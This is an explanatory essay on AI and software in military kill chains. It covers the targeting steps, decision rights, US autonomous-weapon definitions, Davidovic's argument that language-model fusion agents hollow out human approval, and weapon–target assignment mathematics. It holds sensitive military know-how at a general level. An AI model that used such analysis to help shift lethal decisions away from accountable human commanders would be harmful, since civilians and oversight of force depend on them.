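# Machines as Decision Makers in Military Command Networks and Automated Targeting

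## What is a kill chain, and where are its decisions made?

A military command network is the set of communication links, databases and software through which an armed force gathers information, gives orders and directs weapons. These networks long served mainly to carry information between people, but many now also contain software that picks out possible targets, proposes weapons to use against them and, in some defensive systems, fires. Automated targeting means giving this work to software. Armed forces use "targeting" for the whole process of choosing what to act against and by what means. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) points out that most people think of it as the final act, the airstrike itself. How much a machine decides depends on which part of the process it carries out.

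### The six steps

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, sensors such as radars, drones and satellites follow a search plan based on the commander's priorities and detect possible targets. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the object, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to aim a weapon at it. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In the track step, sensors watch the object continuously. If they lose it, staff may have to repeat the fix step or even the find step.

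The fourth step is called "target". Staff choose the result they want, check the object against lists of protected sites and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use force), match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps. In the fifth, "engage", the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it before carrying out the attack. In the sixth, "assess", staff compare the result with the one the commander wanted and may recommend another strike.

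The steps often overlap. An armed drone can find and fix a vehicle almost at once. Analysts can also run part of the chain backwards, replaying recorded sensor data to trace a vehicle to the base it came from.

This sequence belongs to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge too late to include in the plan, whereas deliberate targeting deals with targets already in it. In US air operations the plan is an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so about five orders are usually in progress at once. A dynamic target may leave staff only minutes to respond. Staff can plan for most things that move, so the Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Its doctrine also says that when staff act in haste, they give less thought to fuse settings and directions of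 attack, a diverted aircraft may carry munitions that don't suit the task, and the crew has less protection.

The kill chain takes place within a slower and larger process, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* describes as a cycle of six phases. "Joint" means that the process spans the land, sea, air and other forces.

| Phase | What people settle | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
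| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | Which kinds of target serve the campaign, within political limits | The targeting annex of the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Which particular targets are valid and lawful | Lists of validated, restricted and no-strike targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which means could achieve the desired result, and with what side effects | A draft list in order of priority |
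| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Which targets the commander approves, and which force takes each | The approved list |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The details of each mission, and its conduct | Orders to units |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the action worked | Advice on striking again or removing the target from the list |

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) fits the two schemes together by placing the whole sequence from find to assess inside phase five. Much has therefore already been decided about a planned target before it reaches the kill chain. Staff may have spent months studying the system it belongs to, such as an air defence network, and several boards may have reviewed the target.

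### Effects, roles and authority

A commander approves an effect, the military term for the result wanted on a target. Destruction is one of many effects. Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from receiving satellite images. In wartime, forces could bomb the ground station. Air Force doctrine suggests that before a war, diplomats could persuade the country selling the images to stop, or the government could buy up the bandwidth itself. Jamming, cyber operations and propaganda also produce effects, and these can do harm. NATO notes that an information operation can set off riots in which people die.

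Network designers often use a simpler three-role scheme. A sensor detects, a decider analyses the information and chooses the response, and an effector carries it out. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, uses the scheme to explain the Digital Targeting Web, a British network in development. In one of its invented examples, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for an island base and destroys some. The data pass automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Such networks are attractive because any sensor could in principle supply data for any effector, though Tollast and colleagues call the seamless version "more a guiding vision than an operational reality".

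The scheme's weak point is its middle term, "decider", which suggests that one mind makes the decision at one moment but doesn't specify whose mind. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review describes deciders as analysing information partly through "human-machine teaming", which could mean anything from using a search tool to using a system that ranks the options.

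Military writing usually combines command and control as "C2", the exercise of authority over forces and the adjustment of their actions as events change, but it helps to separate the two. Command is the authority to set aims, to decide what forces may attack and at what risk, and to answer for the result. Control is adjusting what forces do, such as sending an aircraft to a new target because the old one has moved. In NATO's doctrine, authority passes from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, through its supreme commander in Europe, while control is exercised at the lowest level reasonably possible. A machine could therefore do a good deal of the controlling within limits set by a human commander. But the two overlap. For example, diverting the only drone away from a village is an act of control that also changes what the commander will know when judging the risk to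 the people there.

### One strike, choice by choice

Suppose an enemy missile truck is hiding somewhere in farmland, and a force wants to destroy it before it fires. The force faces these choices in roughly this order, though it may make several at once.

1. Where to look. Weeks earlier the commander ranked mobile launchers as a high priority, and a staff officer assigned a radar satellite and a drone to two districts. A launcher in a third district will probably go unseen.

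2. What counts as a detection. Software compares new radar images with old ones and flags objects of about the right size. Somebody set the threshold. If it is low, analysts get a stream of tractors; if it is high, the software passes over some launchers. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike written by critics of military AI, has a starker version: software scores residents from 1 to 10 for likely membership of the enemy army and classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Whoever picked seven had a hand in every later case.

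3. Whether two reports concern the same object. Ten minutes after the radar image, an antenna picks up a military radio two kilometres away. Either the launcher has moved or there are two vehicles. An analyst who wrongly merges the reports gives one vehicle's identity to another vehicle's position. As Tollast and colleagues note, direction-finding grows less accurate at long range, and an enemy can transmit false signals on purpose.

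4. Whether it is a lawful target. The drone's camera shows a long truck with what look like launch tubes. NATO requires "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. A legal adviser may ask for more evidence before the law's tests are met.

5. Its priority. The nearest aircraft is on its way to bomb a bridge. Diverting it makes sense only if the launcher matters more than the bridge, and the drone that would check the damage has other work as well.

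6. The effect and the weapon. Jamming the launcher's radio might delay a launch, and a missile strike would prevent it. Artillery is closer than the aircraft but less accurate at that range.

7. The timing. The truck has parked near a farmhouse. If the force waits until it is back on the open road, the risk to the family falls, and the chance rises that the truck fires first or disappears.

8. The expected civilian harm. A specialist estimates the likely casualties for each weapon and time of attack. The commander then judges whether they would be excessive for the military advantage gained. NATO's doctrine says that the estimate is there to aid the commander's judgement and not to replace it.

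9. When to stop. If a child walks into the yard, or the "launch tubes" turn out to be drainpipe, someone has to call off the attack. After the strike, someone has to say whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second missile.

An officer gives the order to fire between the eighth and ninth choices. By then perhaps ten people have shaped the strike, and some of them, such as whoever set the detection threshold, may know nothing about this truck.

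The officer's place in the hierarchy varies with the type of target. Under Air Force doctrine, authority to engage a planned target normally passes to the aircraft's crew. For a dynamic target, it should go to the command post with the best information, which may pass it to the crew with conditions to meet before releasing a weapon. Authority over certain sensitive targets stays above the joint force commander. Tollast and colleagues add that ministers and senior officials keep some of these decisions for themselves.

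*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites a breakdown of the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war down to the attack, and concludes that there is no single decision maker. Ekelhof, who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This figure describes their share of the work, not their authority, but it supports her complaint that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the moment of weapon release and neglects the selection of targets in phase two.

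A fair reply to Ekelhof is that release is the step nobody can undo, and until then a person further down the chain can still catch an earlier mistake. But the person at the end relies on what the earlier steps supplied. In the example, an officer who sees one confirmed launcher on the screen has no easy way to learn that it began as two doubtful reports.

### Where software comes in

Most of the software now used in the kill chain is decision support software. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the AI versions as tools that analyse data and offer recommendations to human decision-makers, whereas autonomous weapons select and engage targets themselves. She also argues that the label "decision support" encourages complacency, because people assume that a human will correct the tool's mistakes.

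An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and chooses its own queries and tools. In the launcher case, a decision support system might display the radar detection with a probability beside it. An agent tasked with identifying the object might search old images, request a drone flight and draft a target nomination, with each step depending on the result of the last. An agent can still be part of a decision support system if a person makes the formal decision at the end.

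A human is "in the loop" if the system waits for a person to act, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) applies these terms to whole weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and supervised weapons have a human on the loop who can watch and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, needs no further human action to select and attack targets. The terms are harder to apply to a whole kill chain, because a human may be in the loop for some decisions and not others. For example, a person could give the order to fire in a strike after software had discarded half of that morning's radar detections with nobody in the loop.

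One reason militaries give for automating is the volume of data. Tollast and colleagues write that a British force fighting a Russian combined arms army could face thousands of objects spread over thousands of square kilometres. The army's headquarters and their fallback sites alone would add at least 40 to 45 potential targets. According to some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Tollast and colleagues also mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which no staff could do by reading reports one at a time.

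Targets also move. A launcher that fires and drives off may be open to attack for only a few minutes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes the purpose of its network as outpacing the enemy, from sensing through to assessment. Speed helps less if forces attack the wrong targets. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can draw sensors away from more valuable targets such as supply hubs, and they warn that faster, more scattered targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating it.

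Sometimes a person cannot take part in time. An enemy may jam the radio link to a drone, or a force may field more drones than it has operators. The oldest case is defence against incoming missiles, where the whole chain from search to assessment may have to run faster than a crew can react. Ekelhof notes that no elaborate targeting process precedes such an engagement. People decide beforehand which threats the system may engage and when to switch it on.

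## When does a machine in the chain count as a decision maker?

Software that throws out half of a morning's radar detections affects every strike that follows, yet few officers would call it a decision maker. Whether it counts as one depends on the test. People who argue about military AI rely on three tests, usually without naming them, and these often give different results for the same software.

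Under a test of formal authority, a machine decides only if someone entitled to do so has given it the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make a given choice without asking anyone else. Pentagon statements tend to reflect this approach. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official places responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This establishes who answers for the result but not who made the choice, because a commander also answers for a lieutenant's decisions.

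One test is what happens if no person acts. If the strike goes ahead, the machine is deciding, and if it doesn't, the person is. This applies the distinction between a human on the loop and a human in the loop to one choice at a time, and it may soon matter more in the United States. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. How much the official's assurance covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

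The third test is influence, meaning whether the machine's output determines what people see and which options they choose from. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sorts military AI into five levels of autonomy. It argues that software begins to frame people's thinking at the second level, where it only ranks options and makes predictions and a person still has primary authority. It also argues that intelligence and surveillance software has already narrowed the choices people think they have before any human review begins, but it gives no measurements. Even a paper map has some influence on its user, so the test needs a cut-off. A sensible one is whether the person could still reach a different answer using what the software has left on the screen.

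### Software as a holder of decision rights

Alberts (2017) makes the case for writing down a machine's decision rights in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre that works for the Pentagon. He argues that armed forces routinely give decision rights to software with little understanding of the consequences, and that they should therefore consider explicitly which rights they delegate to "non-human entities", whether robots or programs.

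His reasoning starts from command and not from technology. An armed force can organise command in many ways, and Alberts and Conley (2015), in *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, describe the options along three dimensions:

- Allocation of decision rights: who may make which choices.
- Patterns of interaction: who deals with whom, and whether by fixed procedure or as the task requires.
- Distribution of information: who can see what.

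A traditional headquarters keeps most decision rights at the top, prescribes who talks to whom and shares information only with those who need it. At the opposite extreme, a force spreads decision rights, communication and information widely. NATO research groups found that no single arrangement suits every mission, so somebody has to choose which one to use.

A decision right is of little use without the contacts and information needed to exercise it. Alberts and Conley show this by simulating a targeting staff. In the first version, the staff emailed target folders to fixed recipients, and boards reviewed them on a set timetable. In the revised version, the staff worked from shared folders and could have priority targets reviewed as soon as they were ready. The average time to develop a target fell, though the simulated staff were no better at analysis.

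Alberts describes a command as a network of nodes, each with certain decision rights and some relation of authority to every other node. This description does not require the nodes to be human. In the earlier briefing, automation means delegating selected decision rights to agents that follow specified rules, and autonomy means delegating them within a commander's intent. In either case, a program that can decide something without needing approval holds a decision right, even if no one meant to give it one.

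Alberts thinks people notice that robots, which have bodies and usually a human controller, make decisions, but overlook the decisions made by software inside communications and information networks. Suppose a program drops low-priority messages when a link is congested. It could keep a drone image from the officer who needed it, yet no headquarters would list the program as a decision maker.

He wants the people who design a command to settle, for each machine, what kind of decision they are delegating and how someone can override it. A simple decision is a choice between given alternatives, while a complex one requires someone to think up the alternatives first. Choosing among three listed weapons is simple, but thinking of jamming the launcher's radio instead is part of a complex decision. The kind of decision matters more than the number, because software can handle enormous numbers of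 simple ones.

On overrides, Alberts reproduces a scale that NASA engineers devised for spacecraft. It separates software that acts only with explicit approval from software that acts unless someone vetoes it. The default test is based on this distinction. A veto requires somebody who keeps watching, has the information to judge what is happening, and has practised taking over, and a diagram of the network won't show these requirements.

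He also gives a reason to distrust the formal test. Case studies and anecdotes suggest that when nobody measures how a command is working, commanders usually believe it is working as designed even after it has drifted from the design. For example, an analyst may accept every merge the software proposes on a busy night, yet still be the decision maker on paper because the organisation chart gives the analyst the right to merge two reports.

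Kott and Alberts (2017) say in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* that managers should treat some machines "as entities with decision-making responsibilities" when they design an organisation. They would give a decision to any person or machine that is competent to make it, has access to the necessary information and can interact properly with the others involved. On that basis, they expect machines to do well at sifting large volumes of data. They also expect machines to do well at control, because machines adjust quickly and have no attachment to their past decisions. They expect machines to do badly at negotiating with people, explaining their reasoning and spotting a clever deception.

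The article is based on Kott and Alberts's judgement, not on experiments, and one of its predictions is now dated. They thought people would find it "difficult and infuriating" to state their intent as formally as machines require. Language models accept vague orders in ordinary English. This saves the commander some trouble, but someone or something still has to interpret the order, and now the model often does.

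### One strike under four allocations

The missile truck from the earlier example is parked near a farmhouse, with a drone overhead and an aircraft in range. The truck, sensors and weapon stay the same throughout, and only the decision rights change.

Under the first allocation, the software is a search aid that marks every object of about the right size on the radar images. Analysts can still see the unmarked parts of each image. They identify the launcher, merge the radar and radio reports and choose a weapon, and an officer orders the strike.

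Now suppose an AI agent does the analysts' work. It searches the images, requests the drone flight, merges the reports, discards the other candidates and nominates a single target. The officer sees one confirmed launcher, one recommended weapon and an "approve" button, which the officer must press before anything fires.

A commander who wants to act faster might add a veto window. The agent does the same work, but the commander has authorised it to send the order to the aircraft unless the officer objects within 60 seconds.

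In the last allocation, software controls only the timing of the attack. Analysts identify the launcher themselves and an officer selects it for attack. The officer then lets software release the missile, without a further order, once the truck is back on the open road and well away from any building.

| Allocation | Formal authority: does the machine hold the right? | Default: does the strike proceed if no person acts? | Influence: does its output settle what people choose from? |
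|---|---|---|---|
| Search aid | No | No | Slightly |
| Single nomination | No | No | Yes |
| Veto window | Yes, subject to a veto | Yes | Yes |
| Delegated timing | Yes, for the moment of firing | Yes | No |

Single nomination and delegated timing get opposite answers on every test, and each can go wrong in ways that only some of the tests would detect. If the "launch tubes" turn out to be drainpipe, the agent's nomination explains the mistake, although the agent had no authority to strike and could not fire. If a family drives past just as the missile arrives, the timing software explains why it arrived at that moment, although the software never affected anyone's view of the target.

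The answers also depend on which choice is being examined. Under the single nomination, nothing fires unless someone acts. But the agent also discarded a second candidate, which stays discarded unless someone acts. For that choice the machine passes the default test, and in Alberts's terms it holds a decision right that nobody wrote down. Asking which choices a machine makes is more useful than asking whether it is "the" decision maker in a strike.

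### What the US definition leaves out

Official US policy on autonomy focuses on the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 version said "human operator", but that the meaning is the same because the new version defines an operator as a person.

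According to the Congressional Research Service, the definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An old and fairly simple weapon can therefore qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* names as a candidate Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. A program that could plan a whole air campaign would not qualify if it had no way to fire.

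Under the definition, the system must be a weapon system, because the directive does not apply to anything else, and it must both select and engage targets. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. It allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

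These rules give odd results when applied to the missile truck. Delegated timing is semi-autonomous, even though software releases the missile without a further order. The veto window creates a supervised autonomous weapon only if the agent counts as part of a weapon system. If the single-nomination agent runs on a server at headquarters, the directive does not cover it, because the agent builds the list but does not fire anything. The definition is close to a default test for target selection, and influence is not one of its criteria.

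One reason not to count machines that only influence decisions is that senior officials have limited time for review. They must approve autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories, mostly defensive, before development and again before fielding. If they also had to review everything that shapes a target list, including databases, map displays and translation tools, they would have little time left for the weapons that fire by themselves. But if influence doesn't count, an agent can take over most of the analysis behind a strike without triggering the review.

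*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the directive defines autonomy by function, although people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions. On this reading, software that combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and determines when to strike is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's own sense. The paper's proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. CSIS timed the paper to a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

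This would fix the problem with the veto window, which would count as an autonomous weapon wherever its software ran. It would not cover the single nomination, because the proposed wording keeps "selecting and engaging", and an agent that waits for an officer's approval doesn't engage anything. CSIS also says that any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" would come within the directive's scope. That phrase would cover the single nomination, but it appears in the commentary and not in the definition. CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, not to restrain it, and wants the directive's rules on assurance and accountability to cover the software as well.

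Just Security takes the more cautious view that the existing categories are sound but need clearer definitions. One unclear term is "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack once an operator has selected it. The Pentagon's examples include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against such a formation, and the tanks scatter for cover in the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the swarm may do so, software is deciding which tanks belonged to the group that the commander approved.

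Another difficulty is that a weapon may be able to do more than its users allow. The US defence company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on whether to attack, so Just Security considers it a potentially autonomous weapon serving as a semi-autonomous one. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by use, as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator selected. The Altius arguably fits both definitions. Alberts's vocabulary handles the case more easily because the same machine can have different decision rights.

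Just Security also says it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall, and asks the Pentagon to accommodate them. This is harder than refining the target-group rule, because an agent that only proposes does not engage, so no refinement of "select and engage" will cover it. A rule for such agents would have to start from their influence on commanders' decisions, and neither proposal starts there.

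### Can an agent displace the person who approves?

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes the fullest case that influence can matter more than approval. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, examines language-model agents that do data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors and sources into one picture.

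Programmers of older fusion software had to anticipate what commanders would want to know, but an agent can take a new request in the middle of an operation. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. Davidovic credits this ability to four features and argues that each one takes some judgment away from people.

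Initiative means the agent decides which sensor to use next, when it has enough evidence, and when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule for when to consult a person, but if a language model has to interpret that rule, the model still decides when the rule applies.

Interpretation means making sense of unstructured and conflicting material. Drone footage may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel suggests another number. An agent might treat the mismatch as a clue to what the enemy is doing, whereas older software would average the figures or drop one. People will find it hard to trace how the agent reached its conclusion.

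A goal-directed agent breaks an order into smaller goals and reprioritizes them as events change. If it is told to keep control of the air over a sector, it may work out for itself what to watch and what to intercept first, in effect restating what the commander wanted.

With dynamic memory, earlier observations change how the agent handles later ones. It might accept weaker evidence for a vehicle in shade because its memory includes a case where shade changed a similar vehicle's colour. The agent could then treat two cases differently even though they look identical to an officer, and the officer could not easily tell whether the difference came from additional information or a mistake.

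Her argument is roughly that if an agent with these four features did the fusion and analysis that identified a target, the strike lacks the human judgment that nearly every proposal for governing military AI requires in the kill chain, even if a person approved it. People disagree about what that judgment involves, but at a minimum it should form part of the explanation of why a strike happened as it did. The fusion and analysis mostly explain why a force hit one target and not another. If the agent did that work, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain the result.

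The step about intentions separates agents from earlier software. In Airwars' fictional strike, an investigator could ask whoever set the threshold at seven to explain it. If an agent adjusts its own standard of evidence as it works, there may be no such person to ask.

The most obvious of the three objections Davidovic considers is that a human still makes the final decision. In her comparison, a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but anyone asking why this happened would look first at what the police officer left out. Davidovic argues that a military officer who approves a strike on evidence that an agent selected is in the prosecutor's position.

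Another objection is that people already exercised their judgment when they designed and tested the agent, and many governments accept judgment before deployment as a form of control. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but she thinks an agent that keeps rewriting its own sub-goals takes the outcome too far from anything its designers or commanders had in mind. She admits that how far is too far remains one of the most important open questions in the debate.

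Critics could also point to people who monitor the agent as it works. She takes this seriously but doubts that anyone could follow so much processing in real time without another AI system's help. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring software works rather than whether the truck is a launcher. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

The prosecutor comparison is persuasive, but it does not fully support Davidovic's argument. The prosecutor's judgment counted for nothing because the police officer withheld a decisive alibi and she had no way to discover it. If the alibi had been in the file, her judgment would have mattered a great deal. All commanders rely on evidence that someone else has filtered, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff already do most of the work of targeting. If filtering alone made an approval meaningless, commanders would have stopped making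 decisions long before AI.

Davidovic could reply that in a human staff the filtering is itself human judgment, so the chain still contains human judgment. That is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. An agent displaces the judgment that identifies the target, while the officer's judgment can still explain why the missile hit the truck on the open road and not beside the farmhouse, or why the force struck at all.

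She applies her conclusion only to "a subset" of agents, chiefly those that do data fusion and battle management where lives are at stake. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of some other tools, such as object recognition on one-way attack drones. Even within data fusion, agents have the four features to different degrees. An agent that fetches and displays every image of a grid square from the past week has hardly any initiative and leaves interpretation to analysts. Her argument is strong against the single-nomination agent if it also keeps a memory of past cases, because it then has all four features.

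An agent that drafts the nomination under fixed constraints falls between them. Ordinary code, which no language model interprets, could force the agent to attach every report that contradicts its conclusion and to send every doubtful merge to an analyst. Davidovic herself recommends such components among her safeguards, which implies that designers can take away some of an agent's initiative. An officer using such an agent could find the evidence for drainpipe, given the time and inclination to look, and experiments can test whether people do look.

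It is hard for outsiders to tell how many agents of the strongest kind exist. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, runs on language-model agents. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". NDTV reports that in June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the department was building a network of AI agents for commanders while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

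Davidovic would doubt that last promise. She thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't have any real effect, because a final sign-off would then be "little more than window-dressing". Her recommendation may well be right for the single-nomination agent, but it would be premature for the constrained one, since an officer who can see the contrary reports still has a real decision to make.

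## How does software match targets to weapons, and how well does it do it?

The officer in the single-nomination example saw one launcher and one recommended weapon. Software typically reaches such a recommendation in five steps. It turns detections into tracks, turns some tracks into nominated targets, ranks the targets, removes the weapons that won't work against each one, and scores the options that remain. Every step relies on settings that somebody chose earlier, and a setting can affect the recommendation more than the calculation that uses it.

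### From detections to options

A radar detection records a position and a time. Tracking software links successive detections that could come from one moving object into a track, which has a position, a speed and a heading. If several radars follow the same object, the software also has to merge their tracks. Otherwise a defender might fire at one aircraft twice and run short of missiles for the next.

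*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes a simulated air defence squadron that carries out the whole sequence without human intervention. A long-range radar starts tracking objects about 200 kilometres away, and the squadron's own surveillance radar picks them up at about 100. A command centre merges the tracks. Friendly aircraft answer an electronic challenge with a code, and anything that answers wrongly becomes a suspect, so a friendly aircraft with an outdated code could end up on the list of possible targets.

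The software then ranks the threats with if–then rules. Under one rule, roughly, a very lethal object flying close, fast and low on a strike mission is a high threat. The rules take six inputs: range, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type of object and apparent intent. These allow 1,215 possible rules, but Das wrote only a small set from intuition and expert opinion, then adjusted them in simulation. The software interpolates the rest, so nobody has specified the threat level for most combinations of inputs.

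The user also enters a "conflict level" from 0 (peacetime) to 1 (full-scale war), which affects how the software judges intent. One number entered at the start of a shift can therefore change the ranking of every aircraft that appears later. In 500 simulated runs, Das never found the radar software pursuing two conflicting goals at once. This is evidence that the software follows its rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the ranking rules pick out the right threats.

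Next the software removes pairings that can't work. An interceptor may be out of range, too slow to arrive in time, unsuited to the target or already committed elsewhere. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to reassign weapons during an engagement, contrasts hard constraints, which rule out such pairings, with cost weightings, which only lower their scores.

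The difference matters most when the limit is a rule rather than a physical fact. Suppose a commander forbids bombs within 500 metres of a clinic. If programmers enter this as a hard constraint, the software never recommends a bomb there. If they enter it as a penalty, the software recommends one whenever the target is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. But hard constraints also hide the options they exclude, so an officer who would have accepted an aircraft arriving two minutes late never learns that it was available.

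Scoring is the last step. To use limited weapons well, the software has to compare whole plans rather than score each pairing by itself, because the aircraft best suited to the missile truck may also be the only one that can reach an enemy radar.

### The weapon–target assignment problem

Mathematicians have studied this comparison since the 1950s as the weapon–target assignment problem, which asks how to allocate limited weapons to targets for the best total result. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. With threats numbered *i* and weapon types numbered *j*, it is:

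$$\text{minimise } \sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i x_{ij} \le W_j \text{ for each } j$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of what threat *i* would destroy, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type *j* stops that threat, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of type *j* weapons assigned to it, which must be a whole number. $W_j$ is the stock of type *j* weapons.

In the formula, one weapon misses with probability $1-p_{ij}$. Raising this to the power $x_{ij}$ gives the probability that all the weapons of that type miss, and multiplying across types gives the probability that the threat survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by the value $V_i$ gives the expected loss from that threat, and the program looks for the plan with the smallest total expected loss. An attacker can use the same formula with $V_i$ as the value of an enemy target, and the program then minimises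 the expected value of the targets that survive.

Suppose two missiles are approaching, one aimed at a port worth 10 and the other at a depot worth 4. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping either missile.

| Interceptors for port and depot | Expected loss at port | Expected loss at depot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
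| 1 and 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.00 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan sends two interceptors to defend the port and one to defend the depot. The program can find it by allocating the interceptors one at a time, each to where it saves the most. The first interceptor defending the port saves 7 on average, because it has a 0.7 chance of saving something worth 10. A second saves only 2.1, because it matters only if the first misses, and a third saves 0.63. The first interceptor defending the depot saves 2.8. So the first interceptor goes to the port, the second to the depot and the third to the port.

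Suppose someone had given the depot a lower value. Its first interceptor would save 0.7 times that value, while the port's third would still save 0.63. If the depot's value is below 0.9, the program sends all three interceptors to the port and leaves the depot undefended. Whoever set the values made that choice in advance, possibly in a spreadsheet months earlier, and probably without knowing that 0.9 was the threshold.

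The officer on duty might not notice either. The program reports an expected loss of 2.10 when the depot is valued at 4, but only 1.07 when it is valued at 0.8. The forecast looks better even though the depot has lost its only interceptor, because the program now counts the depot's destruction as a small loss.

### Why large cases are hard

Allocating weapons one at a time always finds the best plan when the weapons are identical, but it can fail badly when they differ. Suppose two missiles each threaten something worth 10, and the defender has one interceptor and one gun. The interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first missile and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second. The gun has a 0.8 chance of stopping the first and a 0.1 chance of stopping the second.

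Using the interceptor on the first missile gives the largest immediate saving, but it leaves the gun for the second missile, where it's nearly useless, and the expected loss is 10. Using the gun on the first missile and the interceptor on the second reduces the expected loss to 4. A program that always takes the largest immediate saving won't find this better plan.

Checking every plan soon becomes impossible as the numbers of weapons and targets grow. Twenty different weapons can be assigned to twenty targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 100 trillion trillion. As Ahuja and colleagues recount, mathematicians proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

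This applies to the worst cases, and programs have become much better at ordinary ones. According to Ahuja and colleagues, no other exact method in 2003 could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, while theirs solved cases with 80 of each. It calculates the lowest loss that any plan in a large group could achieve. If that loss is higher than the loss from a plan already found, the program can discard the whole group without examining each plan. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and solves exactly in seconds some problems that used to take hours.

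*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) still describes exact methods as impractical for real-world scenarios, referring to large allocations with several objectives. It proposes an approximate method for weapons that must divide targets among themselves with little communication. This is harder than the standard problem, in which one computer has all the information and all the weapons fire once. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for the standard problem, but choosing the right numbers and the right objective is still difficult.

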